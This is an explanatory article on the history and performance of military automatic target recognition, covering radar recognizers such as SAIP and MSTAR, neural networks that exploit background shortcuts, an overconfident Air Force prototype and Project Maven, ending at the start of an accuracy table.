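# Automatic target recognition: the record of military machine classification of targets

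## What is automatic target recognition, and how does a machine tell a tank from a truck?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of machines to detect and classify military targets in sensor data, and the name of the research field that studies it. The sensors are radars, infrared detectors and cameras, and the targets are mostly vehicles such as tanks, missile launchers and aircraft. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, traces the technology back at least to the early 1960s, when engineers had optical and electronic devices that could find one picture inside a larger one.

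Despite the name, a person often makes the final decision in automatic target recognition. Dougherty uses a definition from a 1980s working group that covers both machines that run without human intervention and aided target recognition, in which the machine marks candidates and a human decides what they are.

Recognition also has several levels. Detection means noticing that something in the scene may be a target. Classification sorts the object into a broad group, such as tracked or wheeled. Recognition in the narrow sense gives the kind of vehicle, such as tank or truck, and identification gives the model, such as a Soviet T-72 or an American M1. Each step needs a more detailed image than the one before. Engineers often use "classification" more loosely for whatever the last stage of their system does, including naming the model, and the rates reported below are classification rates in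 this looser sense.

Cold War armies wanted such machines because aerial photographs went out of date quickly and there were too few people to read them. NATO planners expected Soviet armor to attack in mass, and a tank column photographed in the morning would be somewhere else by the afternoon. The shortage of readers outlasted the Cold War. In 1996, *IC21*, a congressional study of the US intelligence agencies, urged the aggressive development of automated or assisted target recognition because of an "explosion of available imagery". Drones such as Global Hawk, a high-altitude aircraft then in development, were about to add more. Global Hawk was to carry a radar that could image 140,000 square kilometers in a day, roughly the area of North Korea.

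### What a radar image shows

Much of the work on ground vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes gathered along a flight path into an image of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. The image looks a little like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but a bright pixel marks a spot that sent a lot of radar energy back to the aircraft. A flat plate of armor tilted away from the radar reflects the energy in another direction and looks dark, while a corner where three surfaces meet sends it straight back and looks bright. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reproduces images of an M35 army truck in which the brightest spot is one corner of the cargo bed, where two walls meet the floor. Tall objects also cast radar shadows on the side away from the aircraft.

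A vehicle in a SAR image is a cluster of bright points, and the cluster changes when the vehicle turns because different corners face the radar. The radar that made these images worked at 9.6 gigahertz, a wavelength of about three centimeters, so echoes from two points on the same hull can reinforce or cancel each other depending on a difference in distance of about a centimeter. Even a small turn is enough to change that difference. Changing the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points down at the target, has a similar effect. An open hatch or fuel drums on the back of a tank also add reflecting surfaces that the same model may not have on another day.

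Recognition also depends on resolution, the size of the smallest patch of ground that the radar can separate from its neighbors. A T-72's hull measures roughly 7 by 3.6 meters, so it fills about 25 such patches at a resolution of 1.0 meter and about 280 at 0.3 meters. Wide-area searches generally use the coarser resolution.

### One recognizer, stage by stage

In the 1990s, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works for the Pentagon, built a recognizer that deals with these difficulties in the usual way. It was part of Semi-Automated IMINT (imagery intelligence) Processing, or SAIP, a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Novak and colleagues tested it on data from another DARPA program, MSTAR. The data included radar images of eighteen vehicles, taken at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama in the fall of 1995, and images of about 30 square kilometers of clutter,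 meaning anything in a scene that is not a target, such as trees, rocks and buildings.

Ten of the vehicles went into the recognizer's library, and the laboratory held back the other eight for testing. Six of these were second and third copies of types already in the library, namely the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 (a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle) and the M2 Bradley (its American counterpart). The last two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were "confusers", vehicles outside the library that the machine should label "unknown".

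The chain begins with a constant-false-alarm-rate detector, which looks for pixels much brighter than their surroundings. For a pixel of brightness *x*, the usual two-parameter version takes the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of the clutter nearby and tests whether

(*x* − *μ*) / *σ* > *K*.

Because the threshold rises and falls with the background, a bright forest should in principle set off no more alarms than a dark field, which gives the method its name. The software then groups neighboring bright pixels into objects of vehicle size and cuts out a small image, called a chip, around each. The laboratory set *K* at 3.5, which gave a detection probability (the share of real targets that the system marks) of 0.95. The system also marked 905 false objects in the 30 square kilometers, a false-alarm rate of about 30 per square kilometer.

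Discrimination, the second stage, throws out chips that do not look like any kind of vehicle. One algorithm measures four features of the object (its diameter, its inertia, the percentage of bright pixels and a fractal dimension, which reflects how the bright points cluster) and calculates how far they lie from those of known targets. Another compares brightness statistics in rings around the center of the chip. Used alone, with a detection probability of 0.95, the feature test left about 21 false alarms per square kilometer and the ring test 12. But the two scores were almost uncorrelated, so an object that passed one test was little more likely to pass the other. Combining them removed 875 of the 905 false objects, though the detection probability fell to 0.90.

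Only now does the machine ask which vehicle it has. The library holds 72 templates for each of the ten vehicles, one for every five degrees of turn, each an average image of the vehicle from that direction. To compare a chip with a template, the classifier takes the mean squared error, that is, the difference in brightness at each pixel, squared and averaged over all *N* pixels:

MSE = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²,

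where *x*ᵢ is a pixel of the chip and *t*ᵢ the matching pixel of the template. The lowest error wins. If even the best match is poor, the label is "unknown".

Comparing a chip with every template at every possible position is slow. The two may be misaligned by up to twelve pixels in any direction, which gives 625 positions, so ten vehicles with 72 templates each require 450,000 comparisons per chip. The laboratory first ran a rough match on the 1.0-meter image. The top choice was right only 47.8% of the time, but the right vehicle was among the top five 95.4% of the time. The estimate of the vehicle's direction was also usually close, apart from confusing front and back. A finer match then had to search only the five best candidates near the estimated direction. For this match, the laboratory processed the chip to sharpen its resolution from 1.0 to about 0.5 meters. This two-stage search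 made the classifier about thirty times faster.

| After this stage | Detection probability | False alarms per sq km | False objects left, of 905 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.95 | 30 | 905 |
| Discrimination | 0.90 | about 1 | 30 |
| Template matching | 0.80 | about 0.1 | 3 |

Novak, Owirka and Netishen's *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* describes an earlier Lincoln recognizer with the same three stages. Its second and third stages together cut the detector's false alarms by a factor of 100. In the SAIP test, those stages cut false alarms by a factor of about 300 but lost roughly one in six of the targets the detector had found.

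### Two ways of keeping score

That trade-off between missed targets and false alarms applies throughout the field. Engineers plot it as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with detection probability on one axis and false alarms on the other. Dougherty gives the example of a machine that has to pick out the boys in a mixed group by height alone. If it marks everyone over 6 feet 3 inches, it finds 5% of the boys and no girls. At 6 feet 1 inch, it finds 20% of the boys and wrongly marks 1% of the girls. A low enough cutoff finds 99% of the boys but also marks 90% of the girls. Each cutoff is a point on the curve, and the user picks one. A better sensor or algorithm raises the whole curve, whereas changing the cutoff only moves the machine to another point on it. This is why Dougherty writes that "any performance claim that gives one without the other is meaningless." The curve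 also depends on the group, and measuring height would give a much better one if the boys were basketball players and the girls were gymnasts.

A confusion matrix shows how the machine labels the things it finds, which the ROC curve does not. It has a row for each vehicle the radar imaged and a column for each label. The matrix below condenses the results of Novak and colleagues for unsharpened 1.0-meter images. It leaves out the third copies of the BMP-2 and the M2, which scored much like the second copies.

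| Actual vehicle (images) | Labeled T-72 | BMP-2 | M2 | M113 | Another type | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 with fuel drums (255) | **94** | 7 | 32 | 23 | 61 | 38 |
| T-72 without side skirts (251) | **127** | 19 | 19 | 12 | 56 | 18 |
| BMP-2 (255) | 18 | **129** | 15 | 39 | 48 | 6 |
| M2 Bradley (255) | 16 | 14 | **121** | 36 | 61 | 7 |
| Humvee, a confuser (244) | 0 | 48 | 13 | 145 | 16 | **22** |
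| M35 truck, a confuser (255) | 1 | 8 | 4 | 29 | 38 | **175** |

Bold marks the correct answers. The classifier did worst on the Humvee, giving the correct label, "unknown", to 22 of 244 images and labeling 145 as an M113, a tracked armored personnel carrier. This may be because both vehicles are boxy and a little under five meters long. The classifier rarely mistook trucks for tanks, labeling only 5 of the 499 images of the two confusers as a T-72 or an M1. Its main error was mistaking an unarmored vehicle for a lightly armored one, which would still worry a commander.

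Sharper images improved classification. Over all eight held-back vehicles, counting "unknown" as the right answer for the confusers, correct classification was 45.4% at 1.0 meter, 84.1% at 0.5 meters and 93.9% at 0.3 meters. Fittings still affected the results at 0.3 meters, where the classifier labeled 39 of 255 images of the T-72 with fuel drums "unknown", against 4 of 251 for the T-72 that lacked its side skirts. Artificial sharpening raised the 1.0-meter figure to 73.4%, and the faster two-step version that went into SAIP scored 70.0%. That last test used templates made at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test images taken at 15 degrees, a small change.

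These percentages cover only three of the library's ten types, the only ones among the held-back vehicles, plus two confusers, all at one site. The false-alarm rate in the three-stage test counts only objects in the clutter, so it leaves out errors such as mistaking a Humvee for an M113.

### From a false-alarm rate to a day's work

Even a low rate of one false alarm per ten square kilometers would produce 14,000 false alarms over the 140,000 square kilometers that Global Hawk was to image in a day. If that area held an assumed 1,000 target vehicles, a machine with a detection probability of 0.80 would mark 800 of them, and only about 5% of its 14,800 alerts would be real targets. The rest would be trees, sheds and the like. With twice as many vehicles, the share of real targets would rise to about 10%. The share is low less because of the recognizer than because the area is so large and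 nearly all of it is empty.

Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998), in *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*, give the figures that SAIP's designers worked with. The radar would cover 2.3 square kilometers a second and produce a new scene about once a minute, which left each of two analysts two minutes per scene. A minute's coverage is 138 square kilometers, or about 14 false alarms, so an analyst would have about eight or nine seconds for each, and would still have to examine the real targets and write reports. That would be hard, but perhaps not hopeless if most of the false alarms are obvious at a glance.

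If every alert needs a second look from the aircraft itself, the arithmetic is harsher. Dougherty's study gives a formula for an aircraft that has to stop searching while it checks. With *a* for the area it can search in an hour, *f* for the false alarms per square kilometer and *T* for the hours that each check takes, the area it really covers in an hour is

*a* / (1 + *a f T*).

An aircraft that searches 4,000 square kilometers an hour, the study's rate, would cover only about 520 if it had SAIP's 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer and took one minute to check each. It would spend nearly nine tenths of its time checking false alarms.

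The rate of 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer comes from only three false alarms in 30 square kilometers. If false alarms were scattered at random, that count would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from 0.02 to 0.29, or about 2,900 to 41,000 false alarms per day for Global Hawk. But they are not scattered at random. On other data, Sisterson and colleagues found that the detector averaged 170 false alarms per square kilometer, more than five times the rate at Redstone, with far higher rates in some places. The detector's false alarm rate is therefore not constant, despite its name.

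The test left out several of SAIP's filters, however. The full system also checked what kind of terrain an object stood on and whether the object had been there on an earlier pass, and both checks should remove false alarms that the three stages let through. The complete SAIP may well have done better than 0.1 on the same ground, but the published test did not measure how much better.

### What became of SAIP

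SAIP was meant to produce target reports faster and with fewer people. According to Novak and colleagues, seven image analysts and a supervisor took about thirty minutes to produce a report in a typical conflict. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor would do it within five minutes of receiving the data, cutting the labor from four hours to fifteen minutes. The thirty-minute figure is open to question, since Sisterson and colleagues, at the same laboratory, put the delay in existing systems at five to fifteen minutes. They also explain that the five-minute goal came from studies of how to catch mobile Scud missile launchers, which had concluded that a report must go out less than five minutes after the radar first images the launcher.

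The Pentagon ran SAIP as an advanced concept technology demonstration, a program that gives field commanders prototypes before any formal decision to buy. Joseph and Schmidt (1998), in *The Department of Defense's Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations*, a Congressional Budget Office memorandum, put its expected cost at $123.2 million. The contractors took the system, installed in a military van, to an Army exercise at Fort Irwin in California in March 1997 and to another in New Mexico in April. Both exercises used radar images from a U-2 spy plane. Sisterson and colleagues list seven flights and nearly 24 hours of collection for the New Mexico tests. They helped build the system, and they write that it ran reliably and kept up with the data, and that the analysts "seemed pleased". Their account of the exercises gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and no timings to compare with the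 promised five minutes.

There are fewer records of what happened to the program next. In Commerce Business Daily's *Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP) Residual System* (1998), DARPA announced that it meant to give the defense contractor Northrop Grumman a contract, without competition, for the program's "Residual Phase". "Residual" is the Pentagon's word for prototypes that stay with the units that tried them out. Joseph and Schmidt expected SAIP to end that way and not to go into formal acquisition. Nearly half of the 46 demonstrations they reviewed were headed for the same outcome, so it doesn't suggest that SAIP was an unusual failure.

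Some unit may have used the leftover system for years, but SAIP was not among the few ATR systems that Dougherty listed as having entered service by 2005. Those systems all did narrow jobs: the terrain- and scene-matching guidance of cruise missiles, the radar of the Apache Longbow helicopter and some techniques for identifying other aircraft in flight. Meanwhile, the large volume of imagery that SAIP was supposed to handle had arrived. Commanders were using only a small fraction of what Global Hawk's sensors could collect, because there were too few analysts to read more, and they turned to its radar only when the cameras could not do the job. Dougherty found that false-alarm rates for single-pass radar images at 1.0-meter resolution were up to a hundred times too high to screen what one Global Hawk could produce. If SAIP's false-alarm rate in testing were cut a hundredfold, the example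 above would have 140 false alarms a day, and about 85% of the alerts would be real.

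## How well have recognizers held up outside the conditions they were built for?

SAIP's recognizer had an easy test, at one site and from almost the same angle as its templates. In a war, it would have had to recognize vehicles with turned turrets and open hatches, parked under trees in places it had no images of. Engineers knew this, and since the 1980s they have spent much of their effort on making recognizers work in such conditions.

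### Hopes for the battlefield

During the Cold War, the US Army wanted a machine that could search a wide area and alert a crew to approaching tanks. According to Ratches (2011), *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, the focus until the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan was on finding targets for the weapons of the Comanche, an armed scout helicopter. A helicopter that rises above the trees to look for tanks is visible to them too, so the crew is safer if a machine shortens the search. The Army canceled the Comanche in 2004, before it entered service, so nobody learned how its recognizer would have done in combat.

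The Army's laboratories mostly planned to keep a person in the decision. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs from Image Forming Systems*, reviewed ten years of the laboratories' research, which had focused on aided recognition, with only some work on fully automatic systems. Budget officials sounded bolder in the Pentagon's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* for fiscal 2003, where they wrote that such capabilities were "becoming essential to the Warfighter" and that combining several sensors could significantly raise detection rates and reduce false alarms.

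Recognition methods changed more slowly than the hopes for them. In 2011, Ratches still referred readers to Bir Bhanu's 1986 survey for a synopsis of the types of algorithm.

### MSTAR and the problem of variety

By the late 1990s, engineers could say fairly precisely which recognition problems they could solve. Dudgeon (1998) holds in the Lincoln Laboratory report *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* that template matching works well if engineers know the target's radar image, the background is uniform and the target fills at least 50 to 100 pixels. Recognizers do worse when the vehicle's appearance varies or the scene contains many other man-made objects.

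Adding more templates is a poor solution because the number needed multiplies with each kind of variation. SAIP already needed 72 templates per vehicle to cover every direction. If engineers also wanted to cover 36 turret positions, four depression angles and every combination of five removable fittings, they would need 72 × 36 × 4 × 32 templates, or about 330,000 for one vehicle.

DARPA and the Air Force designed MSTAR, the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition program, to work without such a library. Its recognizer calculated a target's expected appearance as needed. After one stage had found a suspicious object and a second had listed a few possible identities, the recognizer ran a loop that *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition* (Diemunsch and Wissinger, 1998) calls predict, extract, match and search.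 If the guess is a T-72 facing northeast, the software uses a three-dimensional model of the tank to predict its radar signature from that side. It then extracts the corresponding features from the real image and scores the match. The search module revises the guess, perhaps by turning the turret or substituting another tank, and the loop repeats until the software settles on the best explanation it can find.

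The program's planners also wrote down the kinds of variety that the recognizer had to cope with, which they called extended operating conditions. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, list them:

- every direction the vehicle can face, over a range of depression angles;
- squint angle, meaning how far forward or backward of straight sideways the radar looks;
- articulation and configuration, such as a turned turret or added fuel drums;
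- obscuration, either because something stands in front of the vehicle or because of layover, in which the top of a tall object appears shifted toward the radar and covers what is next to it;
- differences between vehicles of the same type.

Keydel and colleagues argue that a predictive model can be adjusted on the spot to any of these conditions, whereas a recognizer that relies on measured examples can handle only what is in its library. That is a real advantage, but someone has to build an accurate model of each enemy vehicle. And the more freely the software can turn turrets and hide parts of a hull, the more easily it can match some version of a tank to a shed.

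Predicting the background is harder still. Ratches reports that his laboratory tested a recognizer on real and computer-generated infrared scenes. The detection probabilities were similar, but the false-alarm rates were very different, probably because the artificial backgrounds lacked the things that recognizers mistake for targets.

MSTAR's data stayed in use longer than its recognizer. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) calls it the most cited data set in the field. The Air Force and DARPA released radar images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, armored carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, at a resolution of about 0.3 meters. In the standard test, as in SAIP's, the depression angle changes by only two degrees between the training and test images.

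Recognizers did less well under the extended conditions. Their scores are hard to compare because researchers have devised more than 33 versions of the extended test, by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's count. Some popular versions use no new radar images and just add random noise to the standard ones or cover part of the target. Researchers also have the test images in advance, which an army facing a new enemy would not.

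### An Army scientist's verdict

In a 2011 review, Ratches judged the available performance "largely deficient compared to the requirements". He had spent almost forty years at the Army's night-vision laboratory and had retired as its chief scientist. The review mainly covers the hardest case, in which a ground vehicle uses an infrared camera to look for other ground vehicles.

False alarms were the main problem. A cluttered scene could produce so many that the operator would switch the machine off. They could also get a crew killed, because firing at a false target reveals the gun's position. Naming a target was harder than detecting it, and camouflage, weather and changes in the vehicle made the results worse. Ratches thought full automation might be unattainable, or at best a long way off.

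Ratches blamed secrecy as well as physics. The Army had plenty of infrared images of military vehicles, but it classified both the images and the details of the sensors. A university group with foreign students could not get the images, so academics developed algorithms using images of civilian cars on American highways. By 2011 the Pentagon had released an unclassified collection of more than 300 gigabytes, which Ratches welcomed, though it covered only one scenario. Secrecy also makes his verdict hard to assess, because he could publish no figures for the systems he was judging.

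The same review records successes. Recognizers gave useful results where clutter was low. They did better from the air than from the ground because a vehicle seen from above has a simpler shape and less of the background resembles it. The aircraft's altitude also gives the distance, and so the size to look for. Software that compared new images with old ones to find what had appeared or disappeared had some success, as did software that detected moving objects, at least when the sensor was airborne or stationary.

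Drawing on a 1996 study of machine-aided search and a 2005 comparison of people and algorithms, Ratches reports that a person working with a machine could find targets about ten times faster than a person alone. People were still much better at telling targets from other things, but they could not get through the images fast enough. The speedup is consistent with operators switching the machine off, because the benefit depends on how many of its marks are false. Ten marks in an open field can spare the crew a search, but a crew given two hundred in a village has to search through the marks.

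### TRACE

Four years later, DARPA was still trying to solve the same problem. Pilots had to fly close enough to see a mobile target before releasing a weapon. Radar could have let them attack from farther away, but according to DARPA, the false-alarm rate of radar recognition was "unacceptably high" for both people and machines. Recognition software also needed more computing power than a combat aircraft could carry. Through its Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments (TRACE) program, DARPA sought an accurate, low-power recognizer that could be installed beside the radar and work in real time, even among decoys and ordinary traffic.

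Deep Learning Analytics of Arlington, Virginia, one of the firms DARPA hired for its TRACE program, used deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from labeled examples which features of an image matter. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA TRACE program using advanced algorithms, embedded computing for radar target recognition* (2015) reported that the company won a $6 million contract. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Deep Learning Analytics Develops DARPA Deep Machine Learning Prototype* (2016) reported that it had a prototype nine months into the 40-month contract. General Dynamics bought the company in March 2019, about when the contract would have run out.

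DARPA now lists TRACE as complete, but its description of the program gives no detection probability or false-alarm rate and mentions no aircraft that carries the resulting recognizer. The purchase suggests that a large contractor saw value in the work, but it is weak evidence of how well the recognizer performed against decoys.

### The network that learned the weather

Deep learning networks now score about 99% on the standard test for MSTAR, a public dataset. It is unclear whether they do so by recognizing the vehicles, and people who raise this doubt often tell a story about tanks.

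In the usual version of the story, the Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified all the held-back photographs correctly but failed on a new batch. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

No documented experiment matches the story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of tellings and found none that led back to a report. They differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and even whether the pictures with tanks were the sunny ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of artificial intelligence, did much to spread the story in 1992. He published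 it twice in nearly the same words, but Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* that he called it a "legend" in only one of the two versions.

The story of a tank detector that had learned only to recognize brightness probably began with a question at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin, in an email reproduced in the online discussion *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*, recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier at which a speaker presented a network that detected tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Kanal remembered that project as so successful that the Army classified the final reports. The team had used a filter that removed overall brightness from the photographs, which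 would have ruled out Fredkin's explanation.

Gwern accepts that networks can learn such shortcuts but argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Modern networks usually start by training on a million or more varied photographs, which no single shortcut can sort, and their accuracy drops on new collections but doesn't collapse. This is a fair point about internet photographs, but radar images of military vehicles are different because one team usually collects them all in a few places.

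### Recognition without the vehicle

Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognizers scored well on the MSTAR radar dataset by using the ground around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test images. They warned against applying MSTAR results to real conditions. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) credits them with the discovery and asks whether newer networks and data have eliminated the problem.

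Shaya trained separate copies of ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs, on whole radar images, on images with a black square over the vehicle, and on images with everything outside a square blacked out. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it could not reveal the vehicle's dimensions. Shaya ran each test three times. Each image's contrast was stretched separately, so overall brightness, the supposed cause of the failure in the tank story, could hardly have helped the networks.

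Besides MSTAR, the study used ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set that Chinese researchers built to be harder. It has about 97,000 distinct images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene. The table gives the share of vehicles that the networks classified correctly.

| What the network saw | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
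| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | about 2.5% |

When a black square covered the vehicle in MSTAR images, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, the network still identified the vehicle nearly three times out of four. A network that sees only the vehicle does almost as well as one that sees the whole image, so the first result does not mean that three quarters of the usual 99% accuracy comes from the background. But together the results mean that a 99% score cannot show whether a network is recognizing the vehicles or the ground around them.

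An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya recounts, suggests that ordinary networks do use the grass. When they removed the background from images given to a network trained on whole images, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the target instead lowered it to 27%. Some of each drop may be due to the network not having trained on images with parts missing.

The result for familiar scenes in ATRNet-STAR may be partly due to the random assignment of images to training and testing. Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates. A network could often have been trained on almost the same patch of ground it was tested on.

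In another test, networks trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil had to classify vehicles in factory, urban and wooded areas. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in the new ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background was now lowering accuracy instead of helping.

But hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, and the networks still got more than two thirds of the vehicles wrong. One reason may be that the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box only 45, so about two thirds of what the "vehicle only" network saw was still ground or shadow. There were also few training scenes, and one contained only 11 of the 40 models. A better mask might recover more of the loss, but background shortcuts don't explain all of it.

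### Would a radar specialist do better?

ConvNeXt was first trained on photographs, so a network trained on radar images might rely more on the vehicle. Shaya tried SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a network trained on a broad collection of data before being adapted to a particular task. Its training data included about 180,000 radar images. SARATR-X matched ConvNeXt on whole images and did better with the vehicle hidden, scoring 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR's familiar scenes. In the new scenes, it correctly classified 16.8% of whole images and 26.1% of images showing only the vehicle.

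Shaya guesses that SARATR-X learned the texture of terrain especially well because it was first trained to fill in missing parts of radar images. The study tested only one such model, with one training recipe, and in the benchmark team's own tests on new scenes, SARATR-X did slightly better than ConvNeXt. Neither team got SARATR-X above 20% on whole images from new scenes.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, reviewed 115 foundation models relevant to radar. They found no significant advantage for radar-specialized models that link images to language over those trained on a mixture of sensors, and they attribute this largely to the scarcity of public, labeled radar images. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, still describe using radar recognizers in real operations as challenging.

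### New angles and missing vehicles

An aircraft cannot always view a target from an angle in its recognition library. To measure the effect on accuracy, Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some depression angles and tested them at others, always with 230 training images per vehicle model. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89% when tested at that same angle. MSTAR's standard test barely measures this effect because its training and test angles differ by only two degrees.

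Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. Networks trained only on images from 30 degrees got 71.0% right at 45 degrees, and replacing some of those images with ones from 15 degrees lowered this to 63.9%. A much larger collection at every angle might give a different result, but Shaya did not test this.

A training library with a few gaps caused a less obvious failure. In one test, all 40 vehicle models had training images at 15 degrees, but only 30 had any at 60 degrees. The networks correctly identified 9.0% of the 60-degree images of the other ten, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training images at that angle. Adding 60-degree images of most vehicles therefore made recognition worse for the rest. The networks labeled 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30 models they had seen at 60 degrees, while random guessing would give 75%. Apparently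 they had learned that anything seen from that steep an angle must be one of the 30. The effect almost disappeared when the two angles were only 15 degrees apart.

An operator would have trouble noticing this, because the networks did fairly well on the 30 models, with 68.6% correct. Shaya proposes a remedy that doesn't require a better network. Because the aircraft's angle is known, software can measure how far it is from the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate, and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large.

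### Beyond the public data

These percentages do not carry over directly to military systems. ATRNet-STAR contains images of cars, buses and trucks, and telling 13 models of car apart may well be harder than telling a tank from a missile launcher. Classified recognizers may also do better because their builders have images of foreign weapons that university researchers never see, and because the systems can check a radar detection against other sensors.

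An experimental Air Force program for recognizing missiles did poorly when testers changed the sensor and viewing angle. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives the public account of Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) also relayed that December. The algorithm first worked with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it was given data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

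This is a general's recollection of one test of a prototype that is now at least five years old. He did not say how many images it involved, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account which change made the prototype perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data and wanted the Air Force to keep going.

The false confidence matters more than the low score, because an operator who trusted only answers with a confidence of, say, 80% or more could still have accepted most of the wrong ones. Shaya's check on the angle would have been a better safeguard, since the testers knew before the algorithm labeled any missiles that the second sensor was pointed almost straight down.

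## What has Project Maven delivered?

The Air Force's missile recognizer was only a prototype, but Project Maven had recognizers working on live drone video by December 2017, eight months after the Pentagon began the project. US forces used software that grew out of Maven in their 2026 war with Iran.

Project Maven's first task was to help analysts review drone video, because drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days in front of video feeds. Maven's software was to mark people, vehicles and buildings for an analyst to check, which makes it a form of aided target recognition.

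Much of what is public about the program comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book about it came out in 2026. She told The Wire China that for several years nobody used the word "targeting", even internally, though the founders always had it in mind. Kraus (2026) reviewed the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praising its neutrality but wondering whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

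### Labels, flickering boxes and Google's exit

To train Maven's neural networks, people draw a box around each vehicle or person in thousands of video frames and label it. Training adjusts the network until its boxes and labels match theirs. According to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*, the first training sets contained 150,000 hand-labeled images by December 2017.

Getting good labels was hard. Manson told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial firms then did the labeling, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

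The team sent early models to an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. In an interview for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explained that the software treated each video frame as a separate picture, so its marks flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too much, and labeled clouds as flying school buses, according to the book review *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The analysts soon stopped using it, much as the tank crews Ratches described switched off recognizers that gave too many false alarms.

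A specialist from the project then worked alongside them to make it usable. They considered whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. But Kraus recounts that more than half of its detections were wrong.

Google supplied some of the early algorithms. In 2018, its employees found out and protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped the promise less than seven years later. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The startup Xnor.ai then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended the work.

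Google's withdrawal had a more lasting effect on who built the display. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, had wanted Google to make a kind of Google Earth for war. He turned instead to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose prototype became the Maven Smart System.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the recognition models, which find objects in images, from the Maven Smart System, a shared map that shows those detections together with radar, intercepted signals, the positions of friendly forces and other data. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. A user can select a detected object, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Large language models now help users search and summarize the data, but Manson says in *Inside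 the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that they do not find the targets in the imagery.

### Accuracy from 2017 to 2024

The first public accuracy figures came from a trial in the Middle East in December 2017, where the software labeled objects in video from a ScanEagle, a small drone. It was right about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% just over a week into the trial, after several updates, according to a Defense One report reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017). Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats the 80% figure.

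| Date | Task and conditions | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
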